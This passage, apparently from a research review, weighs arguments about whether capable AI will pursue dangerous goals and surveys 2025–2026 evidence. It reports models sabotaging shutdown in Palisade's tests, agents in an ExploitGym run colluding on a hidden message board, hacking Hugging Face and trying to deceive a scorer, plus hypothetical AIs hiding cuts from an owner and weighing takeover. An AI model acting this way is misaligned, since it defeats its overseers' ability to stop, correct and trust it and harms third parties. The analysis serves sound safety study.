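Kosoy makes a similar argument about timing. If AI can gain a strategic advantage over everyone else before it can imitate people accurately, at length and at faster than human speed, designs that rely on such imitation would come too late. If AI needs imitation of that quality to gain an advantage, people could use the safer systems to work on the remaining problems, but a dangerous agent could still win if somebody released it before there was a defence.

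Capable AI may well be possible without strong goals, but nobody has shown that such a system can match agents at the most demanding work. Even a good design would have to compete with agents, because, as Gwern Branwen points out, users gain speed and performance by letting AI act. Unless developers coordinate, some may build agents anyway.

### Harm from people with tools

Even if developers solved all these problems and every capable AI only answered questions, a person could still ask one how to make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues list this among the possible misuses of Scientist AI, along with designing explosives, producing propaganda tailored to each voter and helping a government suppress its opponents. The system's accuracy would make it useful for all of these purposes.

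Some invented numbers show how tools could raise this risk. Suppose one person in 10 million would start a deadly pandemic if he knew how. If 10,000 people have the knowledge, the expected number who would use it is 0.001. If a tool gives the knowledge to 500 million people, the expected number is 50. The tool doesn't have to want anything, and the people needn't be any worse than before. (Knowledge isn't enough to make a weapon, so the real increase would be smaller.)

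Bengio's team would have a second copy of Scientist AI refuse questions whose answers are too dangerous. This works only if the person asking can't remove the check or use a system that lacks one. The check also offers little protection against misuse by whoever controls it, such as a government that uses AI to find and arrest its critics. The 2026 safety theorem explicitly leaves misuse out.

### Losing influence without a takeover

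Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to work, fight, pay taxes and take part. As AI replaces people in these roles, they warn, the institutions have less reason to serve them, even if no person is malicious and no machine rebels.

Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxing workers. A general strike would be ruinous, so the government has a reason to keep workers healthy, educated and fairly content. Thirty years later, automated companies provide 95% of its revenue. A strike now hardly matters, and the companies can pay for lobbyists who ask for cheaper electricity rather than better schools. People may still have the vote, but they have lost much of their leverage over the government. This could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

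Competition drives the process. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes an earlier scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in which institutions automate to operate faster, then prefer to deal with other fully automated companies because those deals are also quicker. A company that kept people in charge would lose business. In the scenario, the automated industries eventually form an economy that can sustain itself without humans, and humanity dies out.

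This danger doesn't require AI with lasting goals of its own, but it does require AI that does most of people's work. People would keep more of their influence if AI only gave advice and they made the decisions themselves, but a manager who approves 500 recommendations a day without reading them is leaving the decisions to the AI.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose power. That is a weakness in versions where AI erodes economic and political systems, since developers depend on those systems for money, chips and electricity. People might also notice that they are losing influence and change the law while their votes still count. These scenarios describe a plausible way to lose control, but they don't establish how likely it is.

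### Which arguments survive without the premise

If no capable AI has goals, the standard argument fails at its first step. The arguments of Omohundro, Bostrom and Yudkowsky about AI that seizes resources for its own ends also fail, and Carlsmith's estimate of the risk falls to almost zero.

If most capable AI lacks goals but some has them, the standard argument still applies, but it is weaker because the goal-directed systems would have to overpower people with good tools. Scientist AI would then be valuable even if many developers refused to give up agents, provided it was capable enough to check those agents.

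The arguments from misuse and gradual disempowerment hold whether or not capable AI can be built without goals. They can support serious concern about AI, but they don't necessarily justify the same probability of extinction. MIRI's estimate of more than 90% relies on the premise that superintelligent systems will pursue goals and can't be stopped. A pandemic that someone starts with the help of an AI tool may leave survivors, and people who lose their political influence may still live for a long time. Defending MIRI's estimate without its premise would require separate evidence that these other dangers are nearly certain to end in extinction.

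Suppose someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%, with 8 percentage points from AI that pursues its own goals and 2 from everything else. If she learned that capable AI would have no goals, her estimate would fall to about 2%. If she had divided the risk the other way, her estimate would fall only to 8%, and she would still want laws about who may use the most powerful tools and for what.

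## How strongly an AI must pursue a goal to be dangerous

Even if developers build superhuman agents that plan, persist and find ways around obstacles, these agents may not be goal-directed in the way the standard argument requires, as Grace argues.

The argument's second step, that the systems' goals will probably be very bad for people, relies on something close to utility maximisation. A maximiser has a use for anything that gives it influence over the outcome it wants, which could include every resource there is. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They seem to have no quarrel, since everything could be a red cube. But if there isn't enough energy for both projects, each has a reason to take it from the other. A maximiser could come into conflict with people in the same way, even if its goal had nothing to do with them.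 (Grace makes an exception for utility functions that are easy to satisfy or that concern only the near future.)

### Pseudo-agents

No physical system maximises perfectly, so Grace calls every real system that pushes towards a goal, including a person, a pseudo-agent. On her spectrum from the thermostat to the maximiser, some pseudo-agents would behave almost like maximisers. Others, which she calls weak pseudo-agents, make an outcome much more likely without looking for new ways to achieve it or making themselves more consistent.

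Grace's example is a system made entirely of reflexes. If its body is in the hallway, it moves north. If it is in the kitchen with its hands by its legs, it raises them to its waist. With enough of these rules, it could reliably tidy a house. It wouldn't discover that the house stays tidier if the family is locked out, because no part of it searches for ways to keep the house tidy. She also sees no pressure on it to become more consistent, unless some of its reflexes happen to make it alter itself.

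She then describes a world full of more sophisticated pseudo-agents. Some trade shares, some direct traffic, and some try to make Walmart as profitable as possible. The Walmart systems behave like a person trying to make Walmart profitable. They make strategic plans and forecast the market, but they don't build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains.

The Walmart systems are harder to believe in than the tidying robot. A list of reflexes can't cope with a new kind of competitor, so a system that can must work out new strategies, which means searching for ways to raise profit at least some of the time. It would have to search widely enough to outdo human managers without ever arriving at a strategy that would horrify them. One reader of Grace's essay thought competition would gradually remove this restraint, because a system that tries to be the best possible investor will earn more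 than one that behaves like a human investor. Still, a good human manager can redesign a whole supply chain without ever considering murder, so the combination is possible.

### One shop, five changes

Pursuing a goal "strongly" can mean several things that vary separately. For example, a shop owner might ask an AI to raise profit this quarter. At first, the AI plans only to the end of the quarter, considers only prices and stock, pursues profit a little unevenly, stops when told to, and seeks profit only because the owner asked. It is goal-directed but poses little danger. We can now change these properties one at a time, restoring each before changing the next.

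A system's goal horizon is how far into the future its goals extend. Suppose the AI could spend $20,000 on gaining influence over the town council, which would bring in $5,000 in every later quarter. This is a $20,000 loss if the AI counts only this quarter's profit, but a gain of 39 × $5,000 − $20,000 = $175,000 if its horizon is ten years, or 40 quarters. Gaining power usually takes resources now and brings benefits later, so a short horizon removes much of the reason to seek it. Grace makes the same point about a timed chess game, where a player who cares most about winning the game shouldn't spend the time gathering money to invest in better chess-playing.

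How far ahead an AI's goals must reach to be dangerous depends on how quickly it could gain power. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, the AI safety researchers Jenner and Treutlein (2022) estimated that an AI capable of taking over the world would need less than a year to do so. If so, a goal for the next few years would be long-term enough to be dangerous. Grace observes that people often have goals for years ahead, but rarely for a hundred years ahead.

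If the AI's horizon is again one quarter, but it can consider anything it can do from a computer, it could post false reviews of a rival, withhold payments from suppliers, or record next quarter's sales early. None of this requires a long-term plan. Buyers have a reason to want this breadth, because an unexpected method may be what they are paying for. But the owner can restrict the AI's options from outside, since an AI that thinks of withholding payments can't do so without access to the bank account.

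Consistency is the extent to which an AI applies the same aim in every situation. A large scheme takes many steps that all serve one aim. If a scheme has 50 steps and the AI has an independent 90% chance of sticking to it at each one, the chance that it completes the scheme is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. At 99% per step, the chance is about 61%. A real scheme might still succeed after a few lapses. But inconsistency also makes good behaviour unreliable. An AI that respects the law in 99% of its decisions breaks it in about ten of every thousand. So whether consistency is alarming or reassuring depends on which aim the AI applies consistently.

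The AI may also resist correction. Halfway through the quarter, the owner tells it to stop cutting staff. The AI expects a profit of $100,000 if the cuts continue and $60,000 if they stop, and it could hide further cuts for $5,000. If it counts only profit, it hides them, because that would still leave $95,000. Resistance matters especially because it makes other mistakes permanent. An owner who can still correct the AI can shorten its horizon or close its access to the bank.

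Finally, suppose that profit is the AI's own goal and not just its owner's. We might see no difference during the quarter. But if the owner retires and decides to close the shop, an AI that wants profit for its own sake has a reason to keep it open, while one that worked for profit only because she asked has nothing left to do. An AI that only pursues its owner's goals still isn't necessarily safe, because an owner can ask for something terrible.

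The properties also affect one another. People trust a pension fund manager to plan forty years ahead because she works for the fund's members and they can have her dismissed. An AI that cares only about this quarter but will use any means might commit fraud, though it would have little use for power it could gain only later. The standard argument is most convincing for a system that is far-sighted, inventive, consistent, hard to correct and working for itself. Buyers want inventive systems, and sometimes far-sighted ones, but they tend to prefer moderate autonomy, so demand for useful AI gives no similar reason to expect systems that resist their owners. A defender who has shown that people will build agents still has to explain why those agents would have the more dangerous combination of properties.

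### Whether hard tasks require dangerous methods

One explanation is that the hardest tasks can't be done without goal-directed behavior. Jenner and Treutlein call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably ensures that some objective is achieved, whatever goes on inside it. An AI that only gives advice counts as one system with the people who carry out its plans. The difficulty of the objective is what matters on this view.

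Jenner and Treutlein agree that an AI could drive a car from one place to another without being dangerous. But some objectives, such as preventing all diseases, are beyond what humanity can currently do. Almost by definition, a system that reliably achieved one of these would have to find new and strange ways to do it, so a weak pseudo-agent couldn't succeed. Jenner and Treutlein expect most of these ways to include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people.

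They also expect people to keep setting harder objectives. An AI might win an election for one party by placing advertisements very well, without being capable enough to threaten anyone. If the other party gets a similar AI, the first party needs a more capable one to win, and each further improvement by either party makes winning harder for the other.

A new way of achieving a goal need not be harmful. AlphaGo's move 37 surprised people without hurting anyone, although a program that can only place stones on a board has little opportunity to cause harm. Jenner and Treutlein think that safe ways of achieving hard objectives should exist, but that nobody knows how to build an AI that will reliably choose them.

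The difficulty of a goal might matter, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose 1,000 plans would cure a disease, and 900 of them involve something unacceptable, such as experimenting on people by force. An AI that picks one of these plans at random has a 90% chance of picking an unacceptable one. If it first rejects 99% of the unacceptable plans, 9 remain beside the 100 acceptable ones, and the chance falls to about 8%. For a disease that is harder to cure, perhaps only one working plan in 1,000 is acceptable. The same filter then leaves about ten unacceptable plans for each acceptable one, and the chance rises to about 91%.

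Nobody knows the real proportions. Jenner and Treutlein consider the extremely ambitious objective of preventing anyone else from building AI that destroys the world. They expect that an AI able to achieve it would be catastrophic by default, but acknowledge that this belief rests on "fuzzy intuitions".

Picking plans at random is also a poor model of a trained AI. Alex Turner has pointed out that training selects systems that generate plans, not the plans themselves, and such a system may be very unlikely to generate most of the plans that would work. One commenter accepted this but replied that the systems training selects also depend on which plans succeed. If dangerous plans usually succeed where safe ones fail, and developers reward success, training will favour systems that generate dangerous plans. That is a good reason to worry about rewarding results on very hard tasks, but the effect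 depends on what developers reward and penalise.

### Caring partly about outcomes

Steven Byrnes expects superintelligence to be ruthless by default, but he doesn't think it has to care only about outcomes. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he calls a preference consequentialist if it concerns the state of the world after a course of action ends, especially long after. Other preferences can concern anything, including what happens along the way. Someone who wants her friend to be rich in ten years has a consequentialist preference. If she also wants to be a good friend, she cares how she treats him in the meantime.

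Byrnes calls an AI with both consequentialist and other preferences an impure consequentialist. He strongly expects a superintelligence to have some consequentialist preferences, because the best way to accomplish something ambitious is to want it to happen. He considers three reasons its other preferences might not last.

Competition might eliminate AI systems with scruples if those that care only about outcomes defeat them. Byrnes thinks this is a weak argument because he expects a single superintelligence to gain control and keep out all rivals. He notes that the mathematician John von Neumann was not a pure consequentialist, but an AI comparable to a million extremely fast copies of von Neumann could prevent any other AI from arising. This answer will only satisfy people who also expect a single dominant AI. It is also not very reassuring, since in his scenario the AI with scruples has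 taken over the world. If many AI systems compete for a long time, scruples that make them lose money or influence could still disappear.

As a superintelligence reflects on what it wants, its desires about the future might also crowd out its other preferences. Byrnes thinks this argument is probably wrong, or at least overstated, though he isn't sure. He thinks some people mistakenly picture the other preferences as rules that an AI follows grudgingly while looking for loopholes. But a person who sincerely wants to be a good friend, for example, uses her full intelligence to be one.

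A commenter on Byrnes's essay replied that even a sincere preference might disappear when an AI builds its successor. An AI that wants more people to be alive has a reason to build a successor that wants the same, because then more people will live, but an AI that merely prefers not to commit murder itself has no such reason. It might be like a person who is too disgusted to pick up an insect but happy to have somebody else do it. Byrnes answered that people's notion of responsibility covers this case, since someone who builds a robot to murder her friend has been a bad friend even if she never touches him. He granted that the notion might contain loopholes or fail under closer philosophical examination.

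Byrnes takes the third reason, training, more seriously. Training selects for high reward, and the systems with the highest reward might be those that pursue it by any means. He thinks this is a real danger for the kind of AI he expects, which would learn from rewards as a brain does and wouldn't begin by imitating human text. He suspects the solution is a different kind of reward, closer to whatever gives people compassion.

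In his view, a very capable AI could care about how it acts as well as what it achieves, so capability alone doesn't determine how dangerous it is. But developers would have to know how to give it preferences about how it acts, and the methods he expects them to use by default wouldn't do so.

### Amodei's charge

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticized people who think AI will inevitably destroy humanity for treating a vague argument about incentives as definitive proof. He said they tacitly assume that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it in a clean, consequentialist way (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *On The Adolescence of Technology*).

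He answers that Anthropic's researchers have found models to be far more psychologically complex, and cites their work on personas. Anthropic describes these as characters that a model learns to simulate in pretraining. For example, to continue a story in which a character must choose between helping a friend and protecting his own ambitions, the model has to represent what both people want, much as an author would.

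MIRI replied that Amodei had misunderstood the argument, and quoted Yudkowsky's explanation that the number of goals makes no difference. Writers use the example of a superintelligence that wants only paperclips because it is easier to explain. It could just as well have the utility function

U = 2 × paperclips + 3 × staples + 1,000 × giant clocks.

A superintelligence with three goals can have as much use for steel and energy as one that wants only paperclips, and adding a hundred more goals wouldn't change that.

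Yudkowsky is right that a system with a hundred goals in one utility function still judges every action by one standard. But Amodei also doubts that models are coherent. A model that behaves like a careful programmer in one conversation and a gloomy poet in the next may have no single standard, and Yudkowsky's formula doesn't show that it will acquire one.

Mowshowitz thinks psychological complexity is a way of coping with limitations. He expects it to fall away as AI systems overcome those limitations, as he believes happens when people become extremely good at something. He adds that an AI needn't be a consequentialist to want power, since one that cared about virtue would also conclude that becoming more powerful is good. Such an AI may have a reason to gain power, but it might have stronger reasons to leave people in charge.

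A commenter on Amodei's essay compared two AI programmers. The first asks which actions make it most likely that the software gets written, and notices that taking over the world is one of them. Training has shaped the second to do things that produce good code. It could understand the argument for taking over the world, and even think it sound, but it would keep programming. The commenter noted that people think in both ways. Nobody could have reached the Moon without reasoning backwards from the result, but experts in established fields often just see the right move and make it. The commenter's impression was that current language models work mostly in the second way.

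Another commenter thought it hardly mattered how any particular AI works, because if one developer manages to build a powerful AI that doesn't seek power, someone else can build a more powerful one that does, probably with less effort. This may be true, but the commenter is accepting that capable AI needn't seek power, and is predicting catastrophe based on what the least careful developers will do.

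Amodei accepts a more moderate version of the argument, in which some of a model's many behaviours will be coherent and persistent, and some will be destructive. Models become more coherent as companies train them to complete longer tasks. He thinks that intelligence, agency and coherence, combined with poor control, are enough to create existential danger. His criticism therefore weakens the claim that takeover is inevitable much more than the claim that it is a serious risk.

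### How good an AI's motives must be

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith examined a related argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. (He was about to start a job at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.) Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with a huge mixture of strange preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always be able to get a little more of what it wants by using more matter and energy.

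Carlsmith replies that one such preference gives an AI a reason to take over, but perhaps not a strong enough one. The AI's decision also depends on how satisfied it would be if it behaved, how much it dislikes the methods a takeover would require, and how much it wants to avoid failing.

For example, suppose an AI values its ordinary role at 60, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed attempt at 0, and its dislike of the methods subtracts 20 from any attempt. If it has a 99% chance of success, an attempt is worth 99 − 20 = 79, so it tries. If the chance is 50%, an attempt is worth only 30, so it stays in its role. If its dislike of the methods subtracts 50 instead, it stays even with a 99% chance of success, because an attempt is worth only 49. Its desire for power is the same in all three cases.

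Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares generally assume that the AI is so dominant that it would give up almost nothing by taking over. Grace makes a similar objection with an example from her own life. Controlling the universe would help her find romance, other things being equal, but it would take so many resources and be so difficult that it is never worth considering. An AI might find it much easier. How much easier depends on the AI's abilities and people's defences, so two AIs with identical goals could make opposite decisions about whether to try.

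Carlsmith would like AI systems to follow instructions the way some people refuse to lie. Such a person considers whether what she is about to say is a lie, rather than how to minimise the total number of lies, so she would refuse to lie now even if that meant telling five lies later. An AI that treated instructions this way would obey an order to shut down, even though it could then follow no further instructions. It could also work towards a distant result when asked to, without wanting that result for its own sake.

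These motives wouldn't have to be much like human ones. Image-recognition programs can be reliable enough to use even though they classify pictures in a slightly inhuman way and some altered images fool them that wouldn't fool a person. Similarly, an AI could have strange reasons for refusing to seize power, as long as it did refuse in the dangerous situations it actually met. This standard is much lower than having values good enough for people to safely let the AI decide the whole future. Carlsmith accepts that if an AI optimised the future extremely hard for slightly wrong values, the resulting world would have almost no value.

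The lower standard may still be hard to meet. Suppose the shop owner tells her AI to make as much money as possible without breaking the law. It may look for the most profitable plan that is barely legal, which could do nearly as much harm as an illegal one. If she forbids lying, it may mislead customers with true statements. Writers on AI safety call this the problem of the nearest unblocked neighbour. Carlsmith takes it seriously, especially for an AI with so many routes to power that no list of prohibitions could cover them all.

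He is more hopeful about AI of intermediate ability, whose opportunities people can still restrict and which could help with safety research. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on an AI to turn down power if it is smarter than humans and has strange drives. He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about whether relying on it this way could work.

### The comparison with corporations

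Grace tests the standard argument by replacing "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations are goal-directed, because pursuing goals is profitable. Nobody knows how to give one exactly the right goals, and a corporation that only maximises revenue can be profitable for years before it does serious harm. A large one can also do things far beyond any individual's ability. By the same argument, we should expect corporations to take control of the future and make it about as bad as an empty universe. Most people think corporations cause real problems but don't expect them to end the world.

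One could answer that the people who make up corporations restrain them, or that corporations aren't intelligent or coherent enough to take over. Grace accepts that such differences might matter, but then the argument about AI should include them and show that AI systems won't have the same limits.

Jenner and Treutlein argue that a corporation can't keep increasing its abilities the way AI systems can, because it contains only a small part of humanity, its members only partly share its aims, and coordinating them is difficult. This argument is reasonable, and it implies that a goal that conflicts with human interests isn't enough to make an AI dangerous. The danger depends mostly on growing ability and good coordination.

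AI systems might also have trouble coordinating. A commenter on their reply observed that weapons have made individual soldiers far more powerful over the centuries, but no single soldier can take over a country, because others have the same weapons and anyone planning a coup has to trust people who are willing to betray their government. The commenter thought much depends on whether AI systems would collude, and noted that copies of one system have more in common than people do.

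Suppose a company's plan to hide a deadly defect needs the cooperation of 200 employees, each with an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The probability that nobody reports it is 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2%. If the company replaces them with 200 copies of one AI that all make the same choice, and there is a 2% chance that they choose to report the defect, the probability that none of them reports it is 98%.

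## What the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show

In 2022, Grace described two possible worlds. In one, few AI systems are strongly agentic. The other is full of pseudo-agents, like the systems in her Walmart example, which would "rarely do anything shocking or galaxy-brained". Events since then provide evidence about parts of both scenarios.

Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, expected AI systems to show more initiative as they took on longer tasks. According to the idea of instrumental convergence, that initiative could include gathering resources, deceiving people or avoiding shutdown.

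| Grace's sketches of 2022 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Demand is mostly for systems that transform an input in a known way | Partly true. More companies use chatbots than agents, but the leading developers are building agents |
| Safety concerns reduce the demand for agents, and companies easily build AI without them | The first half is largely overtaken. The leading developers have not put the second half to the test |
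| Training never produces an agent unexpectedly | Hard to judge, because developers now train agents on purpose |
| Incoherent AI systems never make themselves more coherent | The incidents of summer 2026 do not contradict this |
| Agentic systems rarely do anything shocking | Overtaken in July 2026 |

The persistence that Yudkowsky and Soares predicted has also appeared. But Shah, who doubts that training will produce long-term goals, would also expect persistence, and even cheating, on short tasks. The two sides disagree about what causes it. An AI that does something alarming during a task may have a goal of its own that the task happened to serve. Or it may be pursuing the assigned task too zealously, like an employee who bribes an official to get a permit on time but has no goal beyond getting the permit.

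### Models that didn't try very hard

In spring 2025, many models had the opposite problem. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully a model uses its abilities for a goal that somebody gives it. (Shah was one of the researchers.) Their score is

(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

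A score of 1 means that the model did as well as it could, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

In the simplest task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, so two random ones make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose a model's abilities would allow a tower of 18 centimetres, but it builds one of 17.1. It has gained 2.1 of a possible 3 centimetres over the random average, so its score is 0.7. A less capable model that could build only 17 centimetres, and does, scores 1. Unlike a simple success rate, the measure therefore separates effort from ability.

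The model could learn a block's height only by taking measurements with a typical error of 10%. For an 8-centimetre block, one measurement is off by about 0.8 centimetres, but the average of sixteen is off by only about 0.2. To find out what a model was capable of, the researchers first gave it each part of the job separately, such as estimating the height of a single block. They then simulated how well it would do on the full task if it performed each part as well as it had separately.

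Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and most made less than a full effort on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but the model still did not use its full abilities.

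The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full effort. Both scored very high on a task that required them to plan and build two towers of equal height despite random errors and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

This is evidence against strong pursuit of an assigned goal, at least in the models of early 2025. The test measures only effort towards the goal in the prompt, so the result isn't evidence against a model having goals of its own. As Everitt and colleagues point out, developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, and a model that cared about brevity would measure too few blocks. A model saving its effort for a harmful purpose would get the same low score. The study also left out models that reason at length before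 answering, the forerunners of the agents of 2026, because they often invented the results of their own actions.

A later experiment found similar behaviour, goal-directed but distractible. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a language model agent coped well when it had to reach an intermediate goal first, and when the researchers altered its surroundings without making the task harder. But its behaviour changed when they added irrelevant things that looked like goals. This fits a system that takes its goal from its surroundings, and sometimes takes the wrong one, better than it fits a system with a firm goal of its own, which should be harder to distract.

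### Random errors and consistent ones

Suppose two AI systems each estimate delivery times, and each is always wrong by ten minutes. The first always guesses ten minutes too long. The second is equally likely to guess ten minutes too long or too short. Their average squared error is the same, 100, but the first system's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. In general,

error = bias² + variance.

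Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this formula in *The Hot Mess of AI* to ask how advanced AI is likely to fail. A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal should make biased errors, while a "hot mess" should make errors that vary from one attempt to the next and serve no goal. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", so the first delivery system scores 0 and the second scores 1.

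They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. The difficulty of the questions does not fully explain this, because when the researchers divided a model's attempts at the same question into a longer and a shorter half, the longer half was substantially more incoherent, although about as accurate.

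A model's size had a mixed effect on its coherence. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but equally or less coherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks were better both at aiming for the right point and at moving towards it steadily, but their aim improved faster with size.

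Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal. If so, the standard argument describes an unlikely kind of failure. A system whose errors have no consistent direction would struggle to carry out a long plan to take power.

But error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the total error falls. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 30 and a variance of 30, and a large one has 2 and 8. Incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, while the total error falls from 60 to 10. The large model is less biased and hits its target far more reliably, so it would be better at carrying out a long plan, whether the plan was good or bad.

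Averaging several answers to the same question can also reduce incoherence. When the researchers did this with o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. If a model has a squared bias of 20 and a variance of 80, averaging 16 answers cuts the variance to 5, and incoherence drops from 80% to 20%. Averaging isn't always possible for an agent that acts in the world, because it often can't undo an action and try again. But agents that check one another's work might get some of the same benefit.

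The most important limit is that all the tasks had clear right answers. The researchers believe the scoring matched what people wanted. When scoring fails to do so, they worry that consistent errors will come to dominate as models improve, because a capable model will get better at achieving the wrong thing. In July 2026, over a thousand agents faced a test with this kind of mismatch.

### Long tasks and lasting goals

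The agents of 2026 could also complete much longer tasks than those of early 2025. METR measures this with a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. In March 2025, METR put the best model's horizon at about an hour and estimated that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Newer models have horizons far longer than an hour.

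A longer horizon is good evidence of persistence. Suppose a model has an eight-hour horizon, meaning that it completes half of eight-hour tasks, and has the same chance of failing in each hour of work. It would complete 92% of one-hour tasks but only about 3% of forty-hour tasks. To complete more of the forty-hour tasks, it has to detect and recover from more of its mistakes.

METR's eight-hour time horizon is weak evidence of a lasting goal, because the eight hours measure how long the work would take a human. An AI that does the same work in twenty minutes needs to pursue the goal for only twenty minutes, and can then go on to something unrelated. Being able to finish a long task doesn't by itself show that an AI wants anything beyond that task.

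Whether an AI's goal outlasts its task matters less to the danger it poses as tasks get larger. An agent that needs an hour to break into a company's computers doesn't need a goal that lasts longer than that. But if its goal ends with the task, people who survive its mistakes can change the next instruction.

### Tests of resistance to shutdown

The clearest prediction of instrumental convergence is that a goal-directed system will resist being switched off. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave several models simple maths problems to solve one after another. Partway through, a message warned them that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer they were using. OpenAI's o3 disabled the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow the shutdown, and still did so in 7 of 100 when it was told to allow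 it.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, two researchers at Google DeepMind, proposed that the sabotage came from unclear instructions, though it can also be read as an early instinct for self-preservation. The models had been told to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing, but not which instruction took priority. When the researchers added that the shutdown came first even if it left problems unsolved, the sabotage stopped.

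Palisade answered with further tests, in which several newer models sometimes interfered with the shutdown even though the instructions explicitly told them not to. The wording still made a large difference. Models were also more likely to resist when the prompt suggested that they would never run again, which is awkward for the view that only the maths problems mattered. (It may also be a sign that the models had read a great many stories about robots that don't want to die.)

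The effect of the clearer instructions is good evidence that the original behaviour came mostly from a drive to complete the task. A system that had survival as a goal for its own sake would have no reason to stop resisting when someone clarified the priorities, unless it was hiding that goal. This is reassuring about the models' goals, but less so about whether people can stop them. If an agent is emptying a company's bank account by mistake, the person trying to shut it down may not have time to work out which phrasing it will obey. A resistance rate of 7% would mean about 70 failures in every 1,000 shutdown attempts, whatever the reason.

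### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to obtain a hidden piece of data. The instructions told the agents to use only the intended weakness and said they would fail if they used another method. The intended method cannot work for an estimated 30–40% of the programs.

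OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some found a way to leave each other messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them went on to break into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

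The agents hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. They didn't need to steal the answers, because within hours they had discovered a shortcut that gave them the answer to any task in the test. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also go through the record of their work and reject any answer found in the wrong way. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't read those records, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers.

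The investigators also labelled the reasons for joining that appeared in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
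| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restoring or replacing the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These figures are rough. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, did the labelling, and the investigators had no time to check its labels carefully. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was analysing. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what influenced it.

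### Cheating for one another

The figures fit the idea of excessive zeal quite well. Almost every agent was trying to get something that would help it pass the test, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. One of them carried on after noting that the attack was outside the intended scope, that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing it.

Still, the agents were not quite pursuing the assigned task, which was to use one particular weakness. They had given up on that and were trying to look as though they had done it. This resembles the model that learns to satisfy a user by making an unfinished job look finished. It is also some evidence against Alex Turner's suggestion that trained systems need not care about their score, since these agents put enormous effort into winning the approval of a scorer they had only imagined.

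The agents' willingness to help one another is harder to explain by zeal for a task. Many agents shared discoveries that did not improve their own results. Some took part in experiments that would ruin their own chances so that others could learn how the scorer worked, and agents pressured reluctant volunteers. The volunteers often believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway for having already seen the answer, so in those cases the sacrifice was smaller than it looks. OpenAI had also trained agents to collaborate in certain situations, so they may have treated a request from another agent as an instruction.

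The message board also allowed a project to outlast the agents working on it. When one agent met a newcomer with the same task and far more computing time left, it sent over its notes, and the newcomer went on to direct hundreds of other agents. In this case, notes did carry a goal from one agent to the next. Defenders of Shah's view can fairly say that each agent was still working on a short task. But if short tasks are supposed to keep goals short, the agents must also be kept from leaving messages for each other.

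The attack was a consistent error in the sense used in *Hot Mess*. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack, more than 90% joined in. But most of the tens of thousands of agents in the test never used the board, and those that found it were often looking for ways to cheat. The scoring of an impossible task was the kind of exception that *Hot Mess* had warned about.

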